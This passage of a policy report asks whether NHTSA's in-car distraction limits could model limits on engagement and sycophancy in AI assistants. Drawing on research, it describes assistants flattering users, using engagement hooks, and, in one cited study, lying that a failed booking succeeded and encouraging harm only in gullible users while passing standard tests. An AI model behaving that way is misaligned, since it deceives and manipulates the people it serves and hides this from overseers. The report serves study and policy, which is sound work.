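# Limits on engaging features in AI assistants, modeled on in-car distraction rules

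## What in-car distraction rules do and why they could be a model for AI assistants

Driver distraction guidelines are rules for the design of screens and other electronic devices in cars. They limit how long a driver has to look away from the road to use a device, and they list functions, such as video, that should not work for the driver during a drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, issued the US guidelines in April 2013. Makers of AI assistants now face a problem that carmakers have faced since about 2000, which is that the features that attract customers and keep them using a product can also work against them. The car rules set numerical limits on such features without banning the product, so they could be a model for limits on assistants.

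### Driver distraction and the features that outran the research

NHTSA (2013) defines driver distraction as the inattention that occurs when drivers turn their attention from driving to another activity. Visual distraction takes the eyes off the road, manual distraction takes a hand off the wheel, and cognitive distraction takes the mind off driving. Typing a text message involves all three, because the driver looks at the phone, holds it and thinks about the wording. A mildly distracting activity done very often can be as risky as a more demanding one done occasionally.

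The rules go back to a time when car electronics were changing fast. In 2000 NHTSA listed technologies that let drivers phone, fax, send e-mail, get route guidance, run multimedia systems and use the Internet, and on July 18 it held a public meeting about them. Participants from government, the car industry, phone makers and safety groups agreed that they had little information on how risky the devices were, according to News On 6's *Hearing Examines Distracted Drivers*. *NHTSA Driver Distraction Research* (Ranney, Mazzae and colleagues, 2000), a paper written for the agency that month, reported a concern that drivers were making dangerous decisions about when to use devices, and that this could get worse as devices became more available and easier to use. People may use a device more when it is easier to use, even though each use should distract them less.

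The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, the carmakers' trade body, wanted concern about distraction weighed against the devices' safety benefits and consumer demand (The Auto Channel, *Reducing Driver Distractions is Everyone's Responsibility*, 2000). The law firm Holland & Knight (2000) reported that NHTSA's deputy head, Rosalyn Millman, told the meeting that driver education alone would not be a sufficient response from the industry. The industry would therefore also have to address distraction through the design of the devices.

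Research lagged several years behind the products. NHTSA's best evidence came from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, for which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors and let their owners drive as usual for about a year. The data, from January 2003 to July 2004, cover 241 drivers, almost 43,000 hours and 82 crashes, most of them too minor for a police report. They include no text messaging because it became popular only later. NHTSA acknowledged this gap, and a similar one for smartphones, when it proposed the guidelines in 2012. Carmakers were already adding new technology before then. Nearly 70 percent of new 2007 vehicles worked with MP3 players, and Chrysler was putting wireless Internet into all its 2009 models, according to the engineer John D. Lee in *Driving Attention*.

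In 2010, distraction played a part in an estimated 899,000 police-reported crashes in the US, 17 percent of the total, and in 3,092 deaths. Police named a built-in device or control in only 26,000 of those crashes. The true number is probably higher, since many reports do not specify what distracted the driver, but built-in screens were never the largest source of distraction.

### The 2013 guidelines in outline

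NHTSA's guidelines list some functions for lockout, which means that the driver can't use them while driving. The list includes video unrelated to driving, most photographs and graphics, text that scrolls by itself, and typing for messages or web browsing. It also covers text for reading, such as books, web pages, social media posts and advertisements. Two-dimensional navigation maps and reversing cameras stay available. In a car with an automatic gearbox, "driving" means that the engine or motor is on and the gearbox is not in Park, so the lockout still applies at a red light but ends when the driver shifts into Park.

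Everything else that a driver does by looking and touching has to pass a timed test, in a driving simulator or with equipment that blocks the driver's view at intervals. Drivers should be able to complete the task with glances away from the road that last no more than 2 seconds each and 12 seconds in total. NHTSA based the 12-second limit on the effort of tuning a radio by hand. If a task fails, the car should lock it out too. The US Department of Transportation's announcement of the rules, *U.S. DOT Releases Guidelines to Minimize In-Vehicle Distractions*, cited a study in which text messaging took drivers' eyes off the road for an average of 23.3 seconds.

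Six principles stand behind the list and the test:

- Drivers should spend most of their time looking where they are going.
- Using a device should never take both hands off the wheel.
- No secondary task (anything other than controlling the car) should distract more than manual radio tuning.
- The driver should be able to interrupt any task at any time.
- The driver, and not the device, should control the pace.
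- Displays should be easy to see and their content easy to make out.

The principles of interruptibility and pace apply most directly to assistants, because they concern the back-and-forth between a person and a machine. Under NHTSA's interruptibility principle, a driver who looks up for a junction while entering an address should find the partial entry still there afterwards, with some indication of where to resume. A device may return to an earlier screen after a pause, but only from a low-priority state that the driver can reach again with a single input or at most four presses of one button. Scrolling text violates the pace principle because the reader has to keep up with it.

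NHTSA also recommends an off switch for every device that is not essential to driving. Before it added this recommendation, carmakers had argued that their customers demanded the ability to do more and more while driving. The National Safety Council, a safety nonprofit, replied that consumers "who know better" might demand the opposite, and asked for a way to turn the systems off.

NHTSA's guidelines are voluntary and grew out of the industry's own. After NHTSA challenged the industry to respond at the July 2000 meeting, the Alliance drafted a set of principles based largely on 1999 European Commission recommendations. A working group of carmakers, engineers and safety organizations turned the draft into 24 principles with criteria and test procedures. The resulting document, the Driver Focus-Telematics Working Group's *Statement of Principles, Criteria and Verification Procedures on Driver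 Interactions* (2006), is known as the Alliance guidelines. Its principles already included brief glances, interruptible tasks and no video in the driver's view in a moving car. NHTSA judged the Alliance guidelines the most complete set in existence and made parts of them stricter.

NHTSA left out voice control and cognitive distraction, partly because the riskiest activities in its data were ones that drivers do with their eyes and hands, and partly because cognitive distraction was harder to measure. This matters for any comparison with AI because a conversation's effects on a person are closer to what NHTSA left out.

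### AI assistants, engagement and sycophancy

In this report, an AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to converse with people and do tasks for them. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini and companion chatbots such as Replika. Some laws and articles treat companion chatbots as a separate class. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) argues against this on the grounds that many people use general chatbots for company, and that the risks come from the underlying technology and design features, regardless of how a product is marketed.

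Engagement is how much people use a product. Companies can measure it in time, messages, return visits or retention (the share of users who still use the product after a set period). Engagement optimization means training or designing a product to raise these numbers. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behavior in AI, has a usable checklist for spotting what it calls engagement hooks in a single reply. These are tactics that prolong a conversation, invite a return visit or foster emotional dependency beyond anything the user asked for. Examples are cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence, and invitations to come back without a task to return to.

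Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users when doing so is inaccurate or doesn't serve their interests. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists excessive agreement, flattery and mirroring a user's views as the typical forms.

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she will give notice at her job on Friday, with no savings, to open a candle shop, and asks what it thinks. A sycophantic reply calls the plan brave and says she is clearly ready. A better reply could be just as warm but would ask how she will pay the rent until the shop has customers. If the reply ends by offering to reveal the one mistake that ruins most new shops, that offer is an engagement hook, because the assistant could have just named the mistake. The two faults can occur separately. An assistant can flatter someone in one short answer without trying to prolong the conversation, or use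 cliffhangers to keep someone talking for an hour while getting every fact right.

### The parallel and its main difference

Cars and AI assistants are alike in that people can like a feature, buy the product for it, and lose something through it that is hard for them to notice. For drivers, the loss is attention to the road. Most glances at a screen end without incident, so the driver gets no sign that the risk went up. Lee cites a survey of 1,000 drivers in which 80 percent thought they drove more safely than average, and suggests that such confidence encourages people to divide their attention.

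Engaging features in AI assistants can deprive users of honest advice or take up more of their time than they intended. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Your AI sycophant will see you now* describes a study in *Science* by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, who tested 11 leading AI systems. The systems told people that their choices made sense about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when the choices involved deception or harm. Users could not tell the difference, preferred the flattery and said they would come back. The evidence on engagement hooks comes from companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes six tactics these apps use when a user says goodbye, and reports that people stayed longer than they had intended. Heavy-handed tactics tended to provoke a backlash. Subtler ones, such as hinting that the user is about to miss something,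 may prolong use without anyone noticing, so companies have more reason to choose them.

Some users notice manipulative features. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of language models in mental health support, one participant said that learning about manipulative goodbyes had begun to push them away from the apps. But this participant needed outside information to recognize the problem, much as a driver needs crash statistics collected by others to judge the risk of distraction.

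The main difference is that a driver always has another task, driving, and a lapse in attention can cause a crash, which police can record and researchers can count. A person talking to an assistant may have no other task, and the conversation may be exactly what they want and a good use of an hour. It also seldom endangers strangers, and danger to strangers is a large part of the case for limiting what people do in their own cars.

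Driving studies use ordinary driving without the extra activity as their baseline, and hardly anyone disputes that choice. For assistants, Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the verdict depends on what the user would have done otherwise. The same chatbot may look sycophantic and harmful compared with anonymous strangers on Reddit, but neutral or even helpful compared with a sympathetic spouse or brooding alone.

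It also changes how much a user loses to a limit. A driver who has to park before reading an article loses a few minutes, but someone who values a long-running conversation for its own sake could lose much more from a cap on its length. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that design decisions that favor some kinds of engagement are never neutral optimizations, because they determine what a system is built to accommodate. Timing is also harder for an assistant. A car's lockouts end when the driver shifts into Park, while an assistant usually has no comparable signal that its user is free to talk or should be asleep.

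The difference is larger in some conversations than in others. Someone with one question about a tax form has a task, and extra turns of conversation get in the way of it much as a fiddly menu gets in the way of driving. Some conversations also cause recognizable harm outside the chat. A writer in Undark (2025) argues that sycophancy that reinforces a user's fantasies should count as a safety failure, not a matter of style. The car model probably fits these cases best and open-ended companionship worst.

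### Whether anyone has proposed it

There appears to be no published proposal to apply the car limits to AI assistants. The closest extension is NHTSA (2016), which proposed similar guidelines for phones and other portable devices used in cars, with a "Driver Mode" that would restrict them only while the user is driving. Hargreaves reports in *AI infotainment systems* that carmakers are now adding ChatGPT and Gemini to dashboards, but this raises the same concern about drivers' attention, and the 2013 guidelines do not cover spoken interaction.

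Several proposals for assistants resemble one part of the car rules. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recommends usage dashboards, optional timers and session limits, which all rely on users to restrain themselves. Georgetown Law (2025) lists interventions as strong as product recalls, but expects few companies to adopt such measures voluntarily because they may reduce revenue. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* comes closest to a pass-or-fail test. It proposes testing models before release and holding back any whose legal answers drift toward the user's preferred conclusion or that disagree by default.

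This report therefore analyzes part by part how a distraction rule might work for assistants, because some parts may transfer and others may not. A rule like NHTSA's needs a measurement that stands in for the harm, a list of functions to ban without a test, a unit to which the limit applies (in cars, one task), a numerical limit, and a test procedure. It also needs a way to handle products that change after they pass, and someone to check compliance. The report first looks at the commercial pressure that a limit on assistants would have to hold back, then examines these parts.

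## How competition for users makes assistants flatter and hold them

A company can end up with a flattering assistant, even if nobody there wants one, by training on people's ratings of replies and then releasing whichever version people use most. Competition encourages both practices, because a company that chooses less popular replies or a less popular version may lose users to a rival.

### How ratings turn into agreement

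Companies first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be a useful assistant. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies in a way that predicts these choices. The company then trains the assistant to write replies that score higher. If raters tend to pick replies that agree with the user, those replies score higher and the assistant agrees more often.

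Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the standard model of ratings, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the idealized case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. β is the strength of the training.

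Suppose a user says something false, and the model agrees in 30 percent of its replies before this training. Raters prefer the agreeing reply 62 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.5. With β = 1, the trained assistant agrees in 41 percent of its replies, and with β = 2, in 54 percent. A mild preference among raters can therefore have a large effect if the company trains hard enough. Training makes the assistant agree less if raters prefer corrections, and it changes little if the model almost never agreed with the false claim to begin with.

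Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user pushes for a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

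How much raters favor agreement is disputed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic had collected ratings for. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply a rater chose, but raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The same study tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, though on the hardest misconceptions it lost almost half the time. So part of the problem is that bare corrections are unhelpful, and companies can fix that part even if people still dislike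 being contradicted.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often the right response, so counting agreeable replies can't separate warranted agreement from flattery. They graded whether the user's claim was valid in three sets of ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public site where people vote on replies) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Much of this came from cases where the user was right. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This means raters' taste for flattery isn't fixed, and a company can partly control the problem by choosing its raters and instructions.

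A product's own users may be the worst raters of its replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, since that person is the most likely to share the mistake. Thumbs-up buttons work this way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, offers some support. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs up more often than average. By contrast, when the researchers used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick among 32 replies to prompts designed to bring out such behavior, the rate of bad replies changed little.

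Better ratings would not remove every source of agreement. Companies also use language models as judges in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when a judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, a small model showed about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Giving an assistant a profile of its user just before the question had a larger effect, averaging about 7 points across 14 models. Users also find it harder to switch to a rival when their assistant remembers them, so companies have a separate reason to add memory.

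### Choosing between versions on live users

Once a company has several candidate versions, it usually compares them in an A/B test, giving each version to a different group of users and looking at what each group does.

Suppose an assistant has 10 million weekly users, and 60 percent of them come back the following week. With a new version, 60.6 percent come back, a relative gain of 1 percent. But the new version corrects users' false statements 84 percent of the time, down from 90 percent. The managers' dashboard shows return visits but not corrections, so they release the new version to everyone.

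A test with about 110,000 users in each group can fairly reliably detect a difference as small as 0.6 percentage points, and a company of this size can easily spare that many users. The release gains the company 60,000 returning users, but if each user makes one false claim a week, it also leaves 600,000 more false claims uncorrected every week. Nobody weighed the gain against the harm, because nobody saw the figure for uncorrected claims. After five such releases, return visits would be up by about 5 percent and the correction rate would be down to 60 percent.

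If the new version is also faster or better at math, people may come back for that, and the flattery ships too, even if it played no part in the gain. Testing more versions makes this worse, for the same reason that picking the best-scoring of many replies does.

A minimum correction rate would change the result. If the company required at least 88 percent, the new version would fail no matter how many people came back. Similarly, under the in-car guidelines, a task fails if it requires too many seconds of glancing away from the road, even if drivers love it.

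### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made mistakes both in training its update to GPT-4o and in choosing which version to release. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's fullest account, explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and that the weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

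OpenAI's April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

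OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the model. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the replies of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

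None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although its own rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The only warning came from people who talked to the model. OpenAI says some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI chose to rely on good test results despite the unease of experienced staff, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

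The release began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

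In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking releases over behavior problems, even when A/B tests look good. That second commitment is close to the floor in the invented example, except that OpenAI itself sets, measures and can waive it.

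Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a March update, known internally as GG, that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding. When an update bundles many changes, it is hard to remove the flattery without losing the improvements that came with it.

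### Retention targets before and after

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, and that this was controversial among staff at the time. By the spring of 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure. One person who worked on GPT-4o called the rise in daily users that came from relying on user feedback a "wow" bump, according to a news report that Low (2025) posted on his blog.

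In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange," telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and the company came to offer a choice of personalities.

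This is the clearest sign that competition affects how agreeable an assistant is, but it doesn't prove it. A company can raise its daily users by making the product faster or more capable, and the reporting doesn't show that anyone made replies more flattering to meet the goal. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Still, OpenAI was under pressure. ChatGPT missed an internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports (1)* (2026).

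### Experiments that trained on engagement directly

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, made engagement its explicit goal and published the results. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the app's conversations to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply and whether the user would press the button for a different one. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies to each message, normally four, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot itself.

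They then followed groups of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues report conversations up to 70 percent longer in their paper's summary, but the largest gain in the detailed results is about 54 percent, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back a month later. Conversation length and retention are evidently different kinds of engagement, and a company can keep its users without keeping them talking for longer. The study didn't measure whether the extra use was good for people,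 though some of it probably was, since they open the app for entertainment.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how training on user feedback might change an assistant's replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, and after training the assistant told them that the booking had succeeded. In a setting modeled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who rewarded it for doing so.

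The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful responses. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in these users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no change. Attempts to fix the problem were only moderately successful. Mixing in safety training had little effect even when it made up 75 percent of the data. Using another model to filter out bad examples stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant then started talking users out of booking.

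Williams and colleagues designed simulated users who reward such behavior, so their study doesn't measure how often real people do. But it does show that a small minority of these users is enough to produce the behavior. The later data on Claude make that minority more plausible, because real users rated risky conversations above average, although severe risks of distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

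In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models through competition. Two candidate messages competed for an audience of 20 simulated people, and the model learned from the winner. The tasks were sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, so this is evidence about persuasion more than about assistants. After training on social media posts, Qwen, a Chinese open model, beat its untrained version 57.5 percent of the time, and the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Llama, the other model in the study, also won more often after the same training, but its share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Competing for an audience seems to make bad behavior more likely but not inevitable, which is a reason to test each product instead of assuming that every popular one is harmful.

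### How companies earn money from use

How much a company gains from extra use depends on how it makes money. Advertising gives the most direct reason to prolong conversations, because every additional message is a chance to show another ad. But Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and postponed OpenAI's advertising plans to improve ChatGPT. This shows that a company under pressure may put keeping its users ahead of earning more from each of them, though it doesn't show what OpenAI would do once ads were running.

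A flat monthly subscription creates different incentives, because heavy users cost the company more but pay the same. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent. Someone who sends 300 messages leaves the company $17, while someone who sends 3,000 costs it $10 more than they pay. The ideal customer uses the assistant just enough to keep subscribing. Such a company has little reason to prolong conversations, so a cap on their length would hardly affect it. It does have a strong reason to make people feel attached to the product, and flattery may be an inexpensive way to do that.

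Computing costs held back even Chai. Irvine and colleagues found that choosing among 16 candidate replies instead of four made conversations about 14 percent longer, but each doubling of the candidates doubled the cost of running the chatbot. They stayed with four, partly because of the cost and partly because slower replies put users off. Cost restrains a company less when it needs to impress investors. OpenAI depends on billions of dollars from them, and gaining users can help it raise money even if it loses money on some of those users now.

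### Whether the market corrects flattery by itself

The case against a limit is that companies already have good reasons to avoid flattery, including their reputations. Users who get bad advice may leave. Many users disliked the April update, and OpenAI withdrew it within days without an order from any regulator.

But the A/B test had favored the flattering version, and the complaints came from the most vocal users, who noticed the flattery because it was absurd. A milder version might have stayed. Some users also wanted the agreeable model back. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it daily, but some of them revolted, partly because its successor seemed cold. A company that reduces flattery can expect complaints too, and some will be fair, since it is easy to remove warmth along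 with flattery.

Companies also say they optimize for long-term value, as OpenAI promised to do after the rollback. This should help where people come to regret an assistant's advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, conversations in which users had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs of regret got fewer thumbs up than average. But conversations in which users had come to believe something false got more than average, and most of those users went on believing it. Someone who never discovers the mistake will stay satisfied. Asking people later can't correct this, so a limit on flattery would need some measure other than satisfaction or return visits.

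## Choosing a measurement that tracks harm

Most safety tests can't count harm directly, because the harm is too rare or too slow to appear during the test. NHTSA couldn't wait for crashes to judge a touchscreen, so it used a surrogate measure, something easy to observe that stands in for the harm. It chose the time drivers spend looking away from the road. A limit on assistants would need a surrogate too. Minutes and messages are the easiest to use because companies already count them, but the evidence that they track harm is weak, and there is better evidence for measuring unwarranted agreement.

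### Why NHTSA measured eyes off the road

Some carmakers wanted to measure driving itself. Mercedes-Benz argued that if drivers stay in their lane and keep a steady distance from the car ahead, nobody needs to check where they are looking. The Alliance also asked for the option of testing a device's effect on driving directly. Lane keeping is also a surrogate, though it seems closer to avoiding a crash than looking ahead does. NHTSA judged that time with the eyes off the road had an established link to crash risk, while lane departures and changes in following distance did not.

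Glances were also easier to test than driving performance. Lane departures are a noisy measure of distraction, because distracted drivers rarely leave their lane on a straight road and attentive drivers sometimes do. NHTSA found that a test of driving performance needed at least 60 participants to match the statistical power of a glance test with 24, and that the two gave essentially the same results. Researchers had also spent more than 30 years improving methods for recording glances, and international standards for those methods already existed.

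### The crash evidence

The link to crashes came mainly from the 100-Car study. Its analysts compared the moments around each crash or near-crash with randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving, and expressed the difference as an odds ratio. Suppose drivers are reaching for something in 10 of 100 clips that end in a crash or near-crash, and in 2 of 100 clips of ordinary driving. The odds are 10 to 90 in the first set and 2 to 98 in the second, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.4. A ratio of 1 means the activity makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means crashes are less common during it.

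Drivers were doing something besides driving in 54 percent of the ordinary clips. The risk depended on the kind of activity. Across the 100-Car data and two similar studies of commercial drivers, odds ratios ranged from 0.4 to 23.2, and the highest were for activities that occupied the eyes and hands. Looking away for more than 2 seconds in a 6-second period raised the risk substantially, while shorter glances had a minimal effect.

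The National Safety Council objected that these estimates rested on an extremely small and unrepresentative sample of crashes. Only 15 of the 82 crashes were serious enough for a police report. All the drivers came from the area around Washington, D.C., and the researchers had deliberately picked many who were under 25 or drove a lot, to record more crashes. The commercial vehicle studies, which covered about 3 million miles, had the same problem, since only 21 of their 4,452 "safety-critical events" were crashes and most were milder conflicts in traffic. Glances were therefore used as a proxy for near-crashes, which were themselves a proxy for crashes.

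NHTSA agreed that the number of crashes was very small, but replied that the 100-Car data were the best available and that it didn't want to wait for a larger ongoing study. This was a reasonable choice for voluntary guidelines, since carmakers would have kept adding screens in the meantime. A regulator can therefore start with imperfect evidence, provided that it has some evidence linking the measure to the harm and revises the measure when better data arrive.

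### One badly timed glance

Better data later supported measuring glances but not adding them up. NHTSA's guidelines limit total eyes-off-road time, the seconds a driver spends looking away while completing one task. The 100-Car result concerned a 6-second period, not a whole task. *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?* (Liang, Lee and Yekhshatyan, 2012) compared 24 formulas for estimating distraction from the 100-Car glances. Formulas that used the length of the current glance predicted crashes and near-crashes better than those that used the history of earlier glances.

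The larger study that NHTSA had declined to wait for led to the National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014), which found that the risk of rear-end crashes and near-crashes depended on when a driver looked away. Drivers who crashed had typically looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to close, and didn't look back until it was too late. Looking away between three seconds and one second before the crash, or before the closest moment of a near-crash, multiplied the odds by 5.9. Adding how much the driver had looked away earlier didn't improve predictions based on those two seconds.

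A long glance is more dangerous than a short one, but most of the crashes in the study followed glances of less than 2 seconds. Short glances are far more common, so more of them coincide with sudden braking ahead.

Two hypothetical tasks each take a minute, and each requires the driver to look away from the road for a total of 12 seconds. The first needs six glances of 2 seconds, and the second needs twelve glances of 1 second. If the car ahead brakes at a random moment in that minute, the chance that the driver is looking away is 20 percent in both cases. But a driver caught in a 2-second glance will look up after another second on average, while a driver caught in a 1-second glance will look up after half a second. The total measures how likely the driver is to be looking away when the car ahead brakes, but not how long the driver will take to look up.

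NHTSA defended the total on the basis of exposure, arguing that more time looking away means more risk, without claiming that risk rises in proportion to time. The 2014 analysts accepted a version of this argument, but they hadn't tested the 12-second limit because they recorded only the last seconds before each event, not whole tasks. Young correctly objected in *Need for Revised Total Eyes-Off-Road Criterion in the NHTSA Distraction Guidelines* that NHTSA had never established that a task's total time predicts its crash risk. The total is still a reasonable measure to keep alongside a limit on long glances, as the guidelines do, but it would be a poor measure alone.

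Minutes spent with an assistant may also track harm poorly. Someone could chat about films every evening for a year without harm, then lose their job because one flattering answer led them to resign.

### What the car rules left out

Looking is only part of paying attention. NHTSA found cognitive distraction difficult to quantify because it happens in many situations and varies from person to person. A camera records much the same picture whether a driver is arguing with a passenger, chatting on the phone or lost in thought.

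Critics thought NHTSA had defined risk by what its equipment could measure. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, pointed out that studies relying on video can't fully assess the mental demands of a hands-free call. It had investigated a 2004 bus crash in Alexandria, Virginia, in which the driver was using a hands-free phone. Young proposed adding a test of whether drivers notice and respond to events while using a device. NHTSA considered this premature because researchers still disagreed about how to run such a test and how to interpret the results.

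Consumers Union warned that limits on screens would push carmakers toward voice control, and that drivers could end up hearing a constant stream of messages and social media posts. NHTSA shared the concern but postponed voice interfaces to a planned third phase of its guidelines. It expected to combine glance measurements with a test of how well drivers detect a signal, but first had to find out which version of that test worked and what score to require.

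The crash data don't settle whether talking is dangerous. In the National Academies study, texting had an odds ratio of 5.6, but talking or listening on a phone had one of 0.1, which means far fewer crashes and near-crashes than in driving without a call. None of the drivers who crashed was on a call. The analysts favor the explanation that drivers on a call look at the road and mirrors instead of at other things in the car. The estimate for calls has a wide plausible range, from 0.01 to 0.7, and covers only rear-end collisions, most of them minor. A driver absorbed in a call might brake in time for the car ahead and still miss a red light. How much drivers looked away also didn't fully explain the effects of either texting or talking, so something else about these activities matters too.

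In *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) had 40 people each drive a moving driving simulator with no voice assistant, with a scripted one, and with one that ran on ChatGPT. Acceleration and lane position varied least with ChatGPT, and people liked and trusted it more than the scripted assistant. This is encouraging, but NHTSA had rejected results like steadier lane position as a stand-in for crash risk. Liking is even weaker evidence because, as Bond and colleagues note, people can prefer interface features that don't help them perform best.

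Even a complete answer about voice in cars would be of limited use for assistants elsewhere. Driving researchers study whether a conversation takes attention away from the road. They don't record whether the other party gave bad advice or whether the driver believed it. Those are the central questions for an assistant, so rules for assistants could follow the car rules' method of choosing a measure but would need a different measure.

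### Time, messages and loneliness

The simplest candidate is time spent using the assistant. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of how ChatGPT use relates to wellbeing. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues. Average minutes per user would therefore be a bad measure of emotional use, because it would mostly reflect the many people who ask about recipes and spreadsheets, not the few who confide in the assistant.

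The companion study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a four-week experiment with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or voice and to have different types of conversation, for example about personal or impersonal topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

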